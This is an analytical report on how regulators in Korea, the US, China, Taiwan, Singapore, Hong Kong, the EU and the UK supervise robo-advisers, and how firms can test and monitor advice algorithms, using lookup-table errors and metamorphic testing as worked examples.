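If the strictest rules apply only to services without human approval, a firm can avoid them by hiring someone to approve. If full technical oversight would cost the firm with 10,000 clients £150,000 a year, an adviser paid £80 an hour who clears 200 cases a day could approve every client's case once a year for £32,000. The firm would save £118,000 by employing a reviewer who may catch almost nothing. Its clients would lose technical oversight and, if they react like the customers of the German savings bank, would be more likely to follow the advice.

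A supervisor could refuse to count a reviewer who has no real influence, much as the European court looked past the lender's formal decision in the SCHUFA case. But the firm could respond by telling its advisers to change one portfolio in 20 by a few percentage points, which would make the override rate look acceptable without helping clients. Seeded-error tests are harder to manipulate, although a firm that runs its own could choose errors that are easy to catch.

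Grading can also discourage firms from removing a reviewer who does no good. A firm that honestly described its service as fully automated would face heavier rules than a competitor with the same software and a token approver. There seems to be no published case of an advisory firm hiring reviewers to get lighter rules, so it is hard to know how common this would be. The problem would probably be worst under a sharp threshold, where one approval step makes a large difference to cost.

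### The price of advice

Stricter rules could make cheap advice unprofitable. According to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about 26% trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. If authorised services became more expensive, some clients would turn to a chatbot, often without realising they would have no formal route to compensation.

Stricter oversight would cost small firms more per client. Oversight that costs £150,000 a year comes to £15 per client for a firm with 10,000 clients but £300 for a firm with 500. A client who invests £20,000 and pays 0.25% a year brings in £50, so the smaller firm could not afford to serve that client.

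As a partial solution, Baker and Dellaert suggest increasing the scrutiny of information technology with the size of the business. They would consider exempting early-stage or small suppliers that sell only to businesses with good reason to check the technology themselves. That exemption suits a supplier whose customers are large banks, but a small advisory firm may have good reason to check the technology and nobody able to do it. Measuring size only at the advisory firm would also be a mistake, because a supplier whose tool serves 20 firms with 500 clients each reaches 10,000 clients. If the supplier paid for the oversight once and split the cost among the firms, each would pay £7,500, and the cost would return to £15 per client.

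Oversight could also make it more likely that many firms share the same fault. If firms learn which designs the regulator prefers, they may all adopt similar ones, and Baker and Dellaert warn that this convergence would increase the risk of catastrophic failure. They propose that regulators award cash prizes to organisations that invent good contests between robo-advisers, so that no single measure of quality dominates. The idea is ingenious but seems hard to run, and a regulator could avoid some of the problem more simply by judging whether portfolios are suitable and letting firms choose their own models.

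### Is automation the right thing to measure?

The harm from a service can depend far more on the product and the client than on the degree of automation. If a one-row mistake in a table like BMO SmartFolio's gave clients too much in equities, and shares then fell by 25%, a client with £200,000 would lose an extra £9,000 to £12,500, while a client with £5,000 using the same software would lose an extra amount of about £225 to £310. An adviser who uses a simple calculator to sell investments bought with borrowed money could do more damage than a fully automated service that offers only cheap index funds.

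Baker and Dellaert base the need for regulation on how many people a harmful action affects, how likely it is and how badly it hurts them. The degree of automation matters indirectly, because software can reach more people but a good algorithm can also make errors less likely.

This is probably the best objection to graded supervision. The main reply is that knowing what is automated still helps a supervisor decide where to look. If a table determines the allocation, a supervisor won't find a fault in it by inspecting advisers' training records. The supervisor can then decide how thorough the inspection should be based on the product, the clients' circumstances and the number of clients. This claim is more modest than saying that more automation always calls for stricter oversight, but the arguments support it better.

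### Oversight with or without a reviewer

A regulator could instead require technical oversight wherever an algorithm shapes the allocation, whether or not a person reviews the result. A firm could then not avoid oversight by adding a token approver. This approach fits Baker and Dellaert's definition of a robo-adviser, which includes both hybrid services and tools that traditional advisers use out of the client's sight. The requirement would have covered all 30 services that Rühr and colleagues classified, because an algorithm built the proposed portfolio in every one.

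The drawback is that almost anything can shape an allocation, including an adviser's own spreadsheet. Treating a spreadsheet used for 40 clients like a licensed tool used for 10,000 would waste money, so the rule would need a minimum threshold based on the number of clients and the possible loss. A regulator would also have to define "shapes". One practical test is whether changing the tool's output would change what clients hold. By that test, a tool could qualify even if the client makes the final choice, and the one the Korean pension savers used would.

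Giving firms no credit for good reviewers seems fair when a fault in the table is subtle, because even a careful adviser may be unable to see it, though firms with good reviewers might complain. But technical oversight cannot replace the adviser's knowledge of the client, so a regulator that adopted this approach would still need separate rules for human review. It could also let a firm retest less often if the firm's advisers reliably stopped faulty portfolios in trials where errors were deliberately planted and chosen by someone outside the firm.

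## Which regulators already vary their rules with the degree of automation?

Several regulators treat automated advice differently from human advice, but none of them measures how much the algorithm decides. Most ask only whether a person takes part in the advice. South Korea tests algorithms that advise clients directly, while Taiwan and Singapore have special rules for services with little or no human involvement. Two American rules instead give firms relief only if the advice comes from software. China's rules apply whenever a firm uses artificial intelligence. Canada has no separate category for fully automated advice, because a registered person there has to determine suitability.

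### South Korea: test the algorithm or use an adviser

Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, sorted robo-advice into four types in March 2016. Its *Plan to Stimulate Financial Advisory Services* (2016) separates services in which a human adviser uses the algorithm to serve the client from those in which the client deals directly with the algorithm.

| | Advice | Discretionary management |
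|---|---|---|
| Back office | A human adviser advises the client, using the algorithm's allocation | A human manager runs the portfolio, using the algorithm's allocation |
| Front office | The algorithm advises the client directly | The algorithm runs the portfolio directly |

At the time, only the back-office types were legal. The FSC planned to allow front-office services that met certain requirements and to start a pilot test that July.

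Under Korea's current rules, a robo-adviser must qualify as an "electronic investment advice device" and pass a screening test, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). A decree under the country's main capital markets law sets the basic conditions. The system has to analyse each client's goals, finances and investment experience, and the firm needs safeguards against hacking and system failure. The FSC's detailed regulation also bars portfolios concentrated in one type of asset or one security. The firm must check at least once a quarter that the portfolio still suits the client, and employ at least one specialist to maintain the system.

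Koscom, an IT company controlled by the Korea Exchange, has run the screening test since 2016. It acts as the secretariat, while outside experts do most of the assessment. Asia Economy's *Smarter 'Stock AI'... Koscom's 'Robo-Advisor Test Center' in the Spotlight* lists diversification, analysis of investor profiles and protection against hacking among the things these experts check. Applicants also run portfolios during the test, so the assessors can see what the algorithm does in a real market.

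An algorithm does not have to make money to pass the Financial Services Commission's testbed. Lee's *Yuanta Securities Robo-Advisor Passes Financial Services Commission Testbed* reported in 2020 that the algorithms that passed the eighth round had an average return of −3.53%. Not requiring a profit is sensible, because a few months of returns are weak evidence of whether a portfolio suits its owner. But it means a pass shows only that an algorithm is soundly constructed and not that it produces good results.

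A human adviser removes the need for the test. Korean law lets firms use only qualified staff to give investment advice or manage a client's portfolio, with an exception for the electronic device. A firm whose qualified adviser gives the advice does not need that exception, even if an algorithm supplies the allocation. The firm in the invented example could have operated in Korea without submitting its faulty table to Koscom, because an adviser approved each portfolio.

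The FSC's description of the back-office types requires only that a human advises the client "utilizing" the algorithm's allocation, and it sets no minimum for what the adviser must add. An adviser who passes on every allocation unchanged seems to fit this description, so a firm could meet the Korean rules with a token human adviser.

By early 2023, Koscom had received 352 algorithms from 118 applicants. Of the 310 it had finished reviewing, 217 (70%) had passed and 93 had failed or been withdrawn. Asia Economy does not report failures and withdrawals separately, which matters because an applicant may withdraw after a serious fault comes to light or because it has run out of money. There seems to be no more recent public count.

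A service that passes the test can advise clients or manage their money without a human adviser. The FSC has since added other benefits, many of them in its *Regulatory Reforms to Promote Robo-Advisory Services* (2019). Until March 2019, a firm needed at least 5.5 billion won in capital to sign up discretionary clients remotely through a robo-adviser. The FSC cut this to the usual minimum of 1.5 billion. It also opened the testbed to individuals, who must register as an asset manager or partner with one before they can sell a service that has passed. And it let asset managers delegate the running of funds to robo-advisory firms, provided the asset managers stayed responsible for protecting investors.

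Passing the test may also give firms a marketing advantage. Asia Economy's *Asset managers can jointly operate with venture firms* describes a plan to let discretionary robo-advisers that have passed advertise their performance. Clients may take the pass as an endorsement of the advertised returns, even though the test does not assess performance.

The most valuable concession lets robo-advisers take discretionary control of individual retirement pensions. *500조 퇴직연금 시장 노리는 RA 핀테크…AI 연금운용 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026) reports that the FSC granted it in late 2024 through its regulatory sandbox, which exempts selected services from particular rules. Korean retirement pensions held 501.4 trillion won at the end of 2025, 75.4% of it in products that guarantee the principal, such as deposits. For individual retirement pensions, the share was 55.7%. The concession could move many cautious savers into shares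 and bonds for the first time, and a fault in the risk score would matter more to them than to people who already invest. The permission is also temporary, since according to Chambers a sandbox exemption lasts up to two years and the regulator can extend it once for up to two more.

According to Chambers, a financial company in Korea that uses a robo-adviser generally owes clients the same duty of care as any other financial company. Korea therefore varies the checks on the algorithm but not the firm's liability.

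A test before launch cannot catch an update that corrupts a table a year later. Koscom monitors the algorithms that have passed and publishes their performance, and in 2023 it said it would monitor them more closely. The quarterly suitability check could also reveal a corrupted table, but only if the system compares the portfolio with something other than that table.

### American pension law: a computer model instead of level fees

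The American rule on computer models deals with conflicts of interest. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs private workplace pensions, advisers generally must not give savers advice that affects the advisers' own pay. Suppose an adviser's firm earns $800 a year if a saver puts $100,000 in the firm's own fund, but $100 if the saver puts it in a competitor's. The law would normally prohibit the firm from recommending either fund to a saver in a workplace plan.

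In 2006, Congress created an exemption that is now section 408(g) of ERISA. The Department of Labor's regulation, 29 CFR 2550.408g-1, took effect at the end of 2011. A firm can choose between two routes.

| | Level fees | Certified computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | A person, software or both | The model alone |
| Can the firm earn more from some funds than from others? | No, though its affiliates can | Yes |
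| Does an independent expert certify the model before use? | No | Yes |
| Does an independent auditor check compliance every year? | Yes | Yes |

On the level-fee route, nothing the adviser or the firm receives, including commissions, bonuses and promotions, may depend on which fund the saver chooses. A hybrid service can use this route with any mix of people and software, because nobody giving the advice has a financial reason to prefer one fund.

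Under the computer-model route, the firm can keep its conflict of interest, and the rules aim to stop that conflict from affecting the model's advice. The model must apply generally accepted investment theories, account for fees and the historical risks and returns of different asset classes, and appropriately weight the factors it uses to estimate future returns. It must also use what the saver has said about age, retirement date, risk tolerance, other assets and preferences. It must consider the plan's investment options without inappropriately favouring those that pay the firm more.

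Before the firm uses the model, an "eligible investment expert" must certify in writing that the model meets these conditions. The expert needs the technical ability to judge the model and must have no material affiliation or contractual relationship with the firm that could compromise that judgement. The certificate describes how the expert tested the model and any limits on the testing. If the firm changes the model in a way that might affect compliance, it needs a new certificate before using the new version.

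An independent auditor must check each year whether the firm followed the rules in practice. The auditor must report to the firm and to whoever approved the arrangement for the plan, usually the employer, within 60 days of finishing the audit. The auditor need not examine every piece of advice, so the audit could miss a fault that affects few savers.

Certification would probably have caught the faulty table in the invented example if the fault had been there from the start. If an unannounced update had corrupted the table later, the firm would not have known it needed a new certificate, and savers might have waited up to a year for the audit.

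The law gives a reviewing adviser almost no role on the computer-model route. The programme may provide only the advice the model generates, and the saver must direct any transaction. A saver may ask for other advice, but nobody connected with the programme may solicit the request. An adviser who noticed that the model had recommended 80% in shares to someone retiring in four years could report the fault, but could not recommend a different portfolio under this route.

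In January 2009 the Department of Labor tried to relax that restriction by issuing an exemption. It would have let an adviser give a saver individual advice after the saver had received the model's recommendations, even if the adviser's firm would earn more from some choices. In effect, this would have allowed hybrid advice with a conflict of interest. Supporters could argue that the saver could compare the adviser's recommendation with an unbiased one. Critics replied that most savers would follow the adviser. The Department withdrew the exemption that November, before it took effect, because comments had raised enough doubt about whether its conditions would limit self-dealing.

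The critics' worry was reasonable, since customers of the German savings bank were more willing to follow advice from a banker than from the AI alone. An adviser who stands to earn a bonus could use that willingness to steer savers away from a certified model's recommendation.

A broader exemption from 2020, PTE 2020-02, lets firms receive pay that varies with the advice if they act in the saver's best interest, charge reasonable fees, avoid misleading statements and keep policies to control their conflicts of interest. It covers an adviser who uses software, but not advice that a website generates with no personal interaction. The Department reasoned that purely automated advice already had the computer-model exemption. In 2024 the Department tried to extend the broader exemption to automated advice, but two federal courts in Texas stayed the change.

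Pension law in the United States comes close to graded supervision. A firm with a conflict of interest needs a certified model if software alone gives the advice, but must meet a standard of conduct if a person takes part. A conflicted firm could add an adviser to avoid certification, much as a Korean firm can avoid Koscom. Unlike in Korea, however, the adviser's own recommendation must then meet the best-interest standard, which is hard for an adviser who passes on the software's output unread.

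### The SEC's internet adviser exemption

The other American rule determines which regulator supervises the firm. Small investment advisers normally register with the states, and advisers with about $100 million or more under management register with the SEC. A small online firm could attract clients in every state and might have to register in dozens of them. Since 2002 the SEC has let such firms register only with the SEC if they advise clients through an interactive website.

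The original exemption let a firm advise fewer than 15 clients in any 12 months by means other than its website, including through human advisers. The SEC removed this allowance in March 2024, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply. A firm must now give all its advice through a working website, to more than one client and on an ongoing basis. Software must generate the advice from information each client supplies through the site.

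Staff can still help clients use the site. But the SEC has long held that they may not expand on the site's advice, and the amendment removed the exception for a few clients. For example, a firm with 1,000 clients who have each invested $20,000 manages $20 million, far below the threshold for ordinary federal registration. If one of its staff phones a client who plans to buy a house and suggests a safer portfolio, the firm no longer qualifies.

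This penalises the kind of call in which a human adviser is most useful. But the SEC wanted to reserve the exemption for genuine online businesses, because many firms had been using it improperly. In 2021 its examiners reported that nearly half of the examined advisers relying on the exemption did not qualify for it. Some had no interactive website, and at others staff could add to the website's advice.

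The exemption does not change the adviser's fiduciary duty or require anyone to test the algorithm, so even a five-row lookup table containing an error would qualify if it were on a working website. A firm with at least $100 million under management can register with the SEC in the ordinary way and employ any number of human advisers.

### China's Article 23

China's main rule is Article 23 of the guiding opinions on asset management that the central bank and other regulators issued in April 2018. It applies to firms that use "artificial intelligence technology" to advise clients or manage their money, and sets no threshold for how much of the work the technology does.

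The article requires a business to hold an investment adviser's licence to offer advice through AI, and bars companies outside the financial sector from using a robo-adviser to enter asset management. Financial institutions that manage assets with AI must follow the ordinary rules on suitability and disclosure. They must also report the model's main parameters and the main logic of its asset allocation to the regulator. Few other rules anywhere require firms to report their core allocation logic routinely.

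For a lookup table, the report could contain everything the regulator needs. But a neural network may have millions of parameters, none of which means much on its own, and the article doesn't say which are the "main" ones. The article also doesn't require anyone to test whether the live system matches the report, so a firm whose update had corrupted its table could recommend the wrong portfolios while the regulator held an accurate report.

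Article 23 also requires firms to set up separate accounts for AI-managed money, warn clients about the inherent flaws of algorithms, keep trading records and monitor limits on positions and risk. Firms must develop different algorithms for different investment strategies to keep them from all making the same trades.

China's provision on human intervention addresses the market as a whole. If flawed or overly similar algorithms cause herd behaviour and threaten market stability, the firm has to intervene and either adjust the AI service or shut it down. The provision doesn't require anyone to review individual clients' portfolios, so a firm could comply without a reviewing adviser, but it would need someone with the authority and technical knowledge to stop the system.

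The licensing requirement has had the most visible effect. In 2021 regulators tightened the rules on who could advise on portfolios of funds, and over the next year several large banks without the necessary licence wound down their robo-advisers. China Merchants Bank closed Machine Gene Investment, one of the best-known of these services, in 2022. The closures show that regulators enforced the licensing requirement, but they are not evidence that the algorithms were bad or that clients did better elsewhere.

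### Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong

Taiwan's industry association for investment advisers issued the country's rules for automated advice in 2017, with the regulator's approval. They define automated advice as a service that works entirely online with little or no human involvement. Staff may help a client complete the questionnaire or explain the proposed portfolio, but may not change or extend the proposal.

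Each firm has to appoint a committee to oversee the development and adjustment of its algorithm. In return, the firm can agree with a client in advance that the system will rebalance the portfolio when it drifts past a set limit, without asking for approval each time. Advisers in Taiwan otherwise need a separate licence to trade at their own discretion. Lee (2025), in *A Legal Study on the Regulation Framework and Liability Attribution of Robo-Advisors*, compares Taiwan with China and the United States and argues that existing law is hard to apply to these services and leaves gaps. (This Lee is not the journalist who reported on Yuanta.)

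Singapore has gone further in rewarding automation. In October 2018 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published guidelines for "digital advisers", whose tools deal with clients directly, with little or no involvement from a human adviser. The firm has to test its algorithm before launch, control who can change it and be ready to suspend the service if it finds an error. The board and senior management are responsible for these controls.

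A firm that manages retail clients' money in Singapore normally needs a five-year track record and at least S$1 billion under management. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can waive both requirements for a digital adviser if its leaders have experience in fund management and technology, it offers only diversified portfolios of simple funds, and it commissions an independent audit after its first year. A digital adviser can also ask to be excused from collecting full information about a client's finances if, for example, its opening questions turn away people the service would not suit.

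The waiver sensibly limits the product as well as checking the algorithm, because a new firm with an untested model can do less damage with index funds than with borrowed money. The exemption from collecting financial information is riskier. It saves the client time, but the firm needs that information to judge how much the client can afford to lose.

Hong Kong applies the same rules to fully automated and hybrid services. Guidelines from the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), in force since July 2019, require an online firm to tell clients how far people are involved in the advice. The firm must also have staff who understand the algorithm, and must test it before launch and review it afterwards. Adding a person to approve the advice would not exempt the firm from these requirements, but it would change what the firm has to disclose.

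The SFC added a rule on human review in a November 2024 circular on language models. The SFC treats using a language model for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. A firm that does this must have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It must also test whether small changes in the wording of a question alter the answer. The rule on human review would make it hard to run a live chatbot that recommends investments, because somebody would have to read each answer first.

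Hong Kong thus bases its requirement for a human check on how likely the technology is to invent facts rather than on how much it decides. A language model that drafts an adviser's recommendation needs the check, while a fixed table that sets every client's allocation does not. This makes some sense because nobody can test all of a language model's possible answers in advance. But the person checking also needs to judge whether the recommendation suits the client, because an answer can describe every fund correctly and still put 80% in shares for a client who should have 40%.

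The Taiwanese and American rules are fairly precise about what a person may not do in an automated service. Korea's rules are much vaguer about what a person must do for a service to count as human advice. A regulator that wanted to keep firms from using token approvers would mainly need to define what the person must do.

### The EU's AI Act grades by use

The European Union already holds firms responsible for the suitability of their advice, however much of it they automate, and its AI Act adds little. The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk list includes assessing whether someone can repay a loan and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A bank that lends to clients against their portfolios could therefore use a high-risk system to decide on the loan and an unlisted one to recommend the portfolio.

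Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. None of these requirements applies to an advice algorithm unless it also has a listed use.

The Act's rules do vary with the degree of automation in one place. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Examples include a tool that does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. If lawmakers added investment advice to the list, most robo-advisers probably could not use this exception, because they automatically evaluate a person's finances and attitude to risk.

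Some advice algorithms fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, which, according to a recital, excludes systems based only on human-written rules for carrying out operations automatically. A five-row lookup table used to select a portfolio would almost certainly be excluded, even though the Act could apply to a chatbot that explains the portfolio.

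EU lawmakers also agreed this year to postpone the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026. It is the part of the Act most likely to affect a hybrid advice service today.

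### Britain and the SEC decide against new rules

Sara Woodroffe, head of consumer investments at the UK's FCA, said in an October interview that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). She was describing the FCA's position, not announcing a formal decision, and Parliament could still legislate without its support.

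The FCA could still vary its supervision as the Mills review recommended, without a new law. For example, it might require test results from a firm whose algorithm sets the allocation, but not from one whose advisers choose the portfolio. The drawback is that firms would have to guess how much evidence is enough, whereas firms in Korea at least know they have to pass a particular test.

The SEC proposed a much broader rule in July 2023 but later dropped it. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest when using technology to interact with investors. The proposal defined technology to include almost any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour. The rule would have applied whether or not a person reviewed the result, so a firm could not have avoided it by having someone nominally approve it.

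Critics of that breadth pointed out that the proposal could apply to an ordinary spreadsheet or calculator, and that firms would have had to examine all their tools for conflicts, even harmless ones. The SEC withdrew it on 12 June 2025 along with 13 other proposals, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. The SEC can still act against conflicts that an algorithm creates, as it did with Schwab.

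### Is there evidence that any of these rules helped clients?

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduced unsuitable portfolios or avoidable losses. The existing evidence mostly covers how many algorithms a regulator tested, how many firms broke a rule, and how much money clients invested.

Korea has the best figures. Asia Economy credits the testbed with making the growth of robo-advice possible, and reports that assets rose from 11.6 billion won in August 2017 to 1.825 trillion won in January 2023. Assets grew more than 150-fold, but from almost nothing, and over the same period the FSC also lowered capital requirements and allowed new kinds of business. Clients may also have trusted the services more because a public body had tested them, which would bring in money whether or not the test works.

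The 30% of algorithms that did not pass are somewhat better evidence, since some of them would presumably have reached clients otherwise. But the pass rate, like an adviser's override rate, does not show how many faults the assessors missed. Koscom could find out by giving the assessors their own seeded-error test, including an algorithm with a table that is wrong by one row.

Researchers could also compare complaints and suitability failures at tested services with those at Korean firms that use untested algorithms behind a human adviser. The two kinds of firm probably attract different clients, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would still be more informative than comparing returns, which depend heavily on how much each client has in shares.

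The main figures for the American pension rule are predictions. When the Department of Labor issued the regulation in 2011, it estimated that better advice would prevent investment mistakes costing savers $7 billion to $18 billion a year. It based this on assumptions about how many people would get advice and how much it would help. The annual audits could have provided real data, but they go to firms and plans, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of them. The same is true of the first-year audits in Singapore.

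The SEC found that nearly half of the internet advisers it examined did not qualify for the exemption, which shows that firms had often misused it. Removing the allowance for a few human-advised clients makes misuse easier to spot, but it does not show whether clients are better off without a person to talk to.

| Regime | Trigger | Extra duty | Relief | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Algorithm advises or manages without a qualified human | Pass the Koscom test; quarterly suitability checks | Can operate without a human adviser; easier remote sign-up; sandbox access to pensions | 217 of 310 algorithms passed by early 2023; effect on clients unknown |
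| US, ERISA 408(g) | Firm with a conflict of interest uses a model as the only source of advice | Independent certification and annual audit | Can earn more from some funds than others | Official forecast of benefits; no published measurement |
| US, internet advisers | Software gives all the advice through a website | Keep the website working for more than one client | One federal registration instead of many state ones | Nearly half of those examined by 2021 did not qualify |
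| China, Article 23 | Use of AI in advice or asset management | Licence; report main parameters and allocation logic; intervene if the market is at risk | None | Several banks closed their services; effect on clients unknown |
| Taiwan | Online advice with little or no human involvement | Committee to oversee the algorithm | Automatic rebalancing agreed in advance | No published evaluation found |
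| Singapore | Client-facing tool with little or no human involvement | Testing, change control and a first-year audit for firms using the waiver | No track record or S$1 billion in assets needed | Audit results not published |
| Hong Kong | Online algorithmic advice, with or without a human; language models treated as high-risk | Testing and disclosure of human involvement; human fact check for language models | None | No published evaluation found |
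| EU AI Act | A listed use, which does not include investment advice | Mainly telling clients when they are talking to AI | Not applicable | High-risk rules not yet in force |
| UK | None specific to automation | Same duties, with more evidence expected as autonomy rises if the FCA follows Mills | None | Too early to judge |

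## What does technical oversight of an advice algorithm involve?

Few countries make an advice algorithm pass an official test, as Korea does, so the advisory firm usually has to check its own. Regulators have published guidance on how to do this. The most detailed lists of controls are in *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), from Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, and *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, from the EU's markets authority, ESMA. The two lists are nearly identical, even in the wording of several items. FINRA published its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* in March 2016, and Morgan Lewis reprints it with the SEC staff's 2017 guidance on robo-advisers.

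| Guidance | Applies to | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA report, 2016 | US brokers | Suggested practices; no new legal requirements | Still on FINRA's website; a stricter SEC conduct rule has covered brokers' retail recommendations since 2020 |
| SEC staff guidance, 2017 | US investment advisers | Suggestions for meeting binding duties | SEC examiners added further suggestions in 2021 |
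| ASIC guide, 2016 | Australian licensed firms | ASIC's view of how to comply with binding law | Current, with minor updates in 2021 and 2022 |
| ESMA guidelines, 2023 | EU investment firms | Firms must make every effort to comply | Current |

The ESMA guidelines took effect on 3 October 2023 (A&L Goodbody, *ESMA Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*). In March, ESMA (2026) said it would consider updating its MiFID II guidelines where necessary. On 30 July, the European Commission asked ESMA for advice on detailed rules under the Retail Investment Strategy (A&O Shearman, *EC call for advice to ESMA requesting technical advice*, 2026).

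Having an adviser review the algorithm's output does not exempt a firm from these controls. ESMA applies its list "even if the interaction with clients does not occur through automated systems", so the list covers a licensed tool that only the adviser sees. ASIC wrote its guide for advice without a human adviser but asks hybrid firms to consider it too. FINRA warns that a broker who uses a tool still has to know the customer and the securities.

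### Purpose, limits and assumptions

A firm should start by writing down what the algorithm is for, how it works and what it leaves out. ASIC and ESMA both expect a design document that includes the decision rules where relevant. For the invented firm, a page might be enough. It would state that the tool splits money between shares and bonds for a single savings goal and ignores debts and assets held elsewhere. It would also include the approved table that matches each risk score to a portfolio, which many later checks depend on.

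The reasons for the table matter as much as the numbers in it, because well-made tools can disagree widely. FINRA cites a comparison by the research company Cerulli Associates of what seven digital tools would recommend to a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proportion in shares ranged from 51% to 90%. On £200,000, the gap is about £78,000 in shares, and a 25% fall in share prices would cost the client with the highest proportion nearly £20,000 more than the client with the lowest. That is about the size of the avoidable loss in the invented example, yet none of the seven tools need have been faulty. Someone who sees a portfolio with 80% in shares can't tell whether it reflects a coding error or a bold investment policy without knowing what the firm meant to recommend.

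ESMA also warns that tools that classify clients or products broadly are not fit for purpose. Most of the firms FINRA reviewed sorted investors into five to eight profiles. ESMA sets no minimum number, so a firm with five profiles would have to show that the clients in each profile can sensibly hold the same portfolio.

ASIC expects at least one person at the firm to understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, and at least one to be able to review its advice. The same person can do both and doesn't need to be able to read the code. The firm also needs a responsible manager who meets the training standards for human advisers. The required understanding is easy to acquire for a lookup table, since the person mainly has to explain why a given score leads to 40% in shares and what could go wrong. ESMA expects a similar understanding from staff who help to define automated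 tools, and it specifically includes hybrid ones.

### Testing with pairs of clients

The firm tests the algorithm before launch. ASIC and ESMA expect a written test strategy with plans, cases, results and a record of how the firm fixed any defects. Testing is difficult because a questionnaire has thousands of possible combinations of answers, too many to work out the right portfolio for each by hand.

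When the correct result is unknown, software engineers can use metamorphic testing, which checks how two results relate to each other. For an advice tool, the tester can invent two clients who give identical answers except about when they need the money. The client who needs it sooner should never receive the higher share allocation.

Suppose that the invented firm's tool gives these results for clients whose other answers are the same:

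| Money needed in | Risk score | Approved share allocation | Live share allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 years | 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 years | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 15 years | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 years | 5 | 90% | 90% |

The tool put the four-year client 80% in shares and the eight-year client 60%, so it failed the test. The tester did not need the approved table, access to the code or an opinion about the right allocation, because no adviser could defend putting a smaller percentage in shares for the client with twice as long to wait. The reviewing adviser had only one client's file and could compare the 80% only with their own judgement. If they thought it was a bit high but defensible, they might have let it through.

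It matters which clients the tester compares, because only one of the table's ten possible pairs reveals the fault. The 15-year client also gets 80% and the 25-year client gets 90%, so neither looks wrong beside the four-year client. However, the tester only needs to compare the four pairs of neighbouring rows, because if the share allocation never falls from one row to the next, it can't fall over a longer gap either.

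A real questionnaire needs more pairs because the fault might appear only with certain answers to the other questions. Suppose it has eight questions, including the one about time horizon, with four possible answers each. The other seven have 4^7, or 16,384, combinations of answers, and each combination has three neighbouring pairs of time horizons, for a total of 49,152 pairs. A computer can easily run these through a lookup table overnight.

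The test can miss faults that preserve the order. If an error moved every client up one row, the allocations would be 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and the tool would pass even though most clients had too much in shares. It would also pass if only the four-year client moved up one row, to the same 60% as the eight-year client. A stricter test that required a shorter horizon to always mean less in shares would catch that error but raise false alarms. Some firms use the lower of a client's risk tolerance and risk capacity, so a very cautious client may rightly get the same portfolio at 8 years and at 25. The firm also needs to compare the live table with the approved one.

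The expected order is itself a conventional assumption. FINRA, for example, says that a 25-year-old investing for retirement probably has more capacity for risk than one investing for graduate school in three years.

Testers can also use pairs to check for conflicts of interest. They change only what a fund pays the firm and check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the algorithm's recommendation depends on the firm's income.

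### Turning clients away

ASIC expects firms to filter out clients who should not get a portfolio from the tool, and is more likely to scrutinise a service that gives every applicant advice. For example, a tool that does not account for mortgages should disclose this and ask whether the client wants advice about repaying one. Clients who answer yes should leave the automated process.

Hybrid firms have an advantage here because they can send such clients to a human adviser. In one of ASIC's examples, a tool for pension advice detects that a client's circumstances are unusually complicated and alerts an adviser. The adviser checks the client's earlier answers with them, asks about anything missing and then gives the advice. If the invented firm sent 10% of its 10,000 clients to an adviser for half an hour each, its advisers would spend 500 hours on them.

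FINRA saw some firms average a client's contradictory answers, which it called a poor practice because the client could end up with more risk than they can tolerate. If one answer points to 20% in shares and another to 80%, the average is 50%, which may not reflect what the client meant by either. FINRA considers it safer to use the more cautious answer but would prefer the firm to ask the client.

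The UK's FCA found weaknesses at this stage when it reviewed seven online portfolio managers and three automated advice firms in 2018. Many of the portfolio managers did not properly assess clients' knowledge and experience, investment objectives and capacity for loss. Without this information, a filter cannot identify and turn away clients who can't afford losses. Firms can test their filters by submitting invented clients who should be refused, such as someone with expensive credit card debt and no savings, and counting how many receive a portfolio.

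### Changes, monitoring and suspension

An algorithm that was correct at launch can go wrong later. ASIC and ESMA therefore expect firms to prevent unauthorised access to the algorithm, record every change and have someone sign off that the firm has followed its procedures. ASIC wants firms to be able to describe all changes over the past seven years, and it wants them to examine the advice especially closely after each change. SEC staff suggest checking that a change would not harm existing accounts, and telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios.

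Weak control over changes to a model can be expensive. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that staff knew about vulnerabilities in the firm's investment models by 2019, but that the firm did not address them until 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost out. Although its clients were not ordinary retail investors, an advisory firm has the same weakness if its staff or supplier can edit a live table without approval.

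The simplest way to monitor a live system is to run the same invented clients through it every morning. One firm FINRA observed tested its tools daily as part of its "ready for business" checks. The example firm would need only five invented clients, one for each row of its table, to discover the next day that the table was corrupted.

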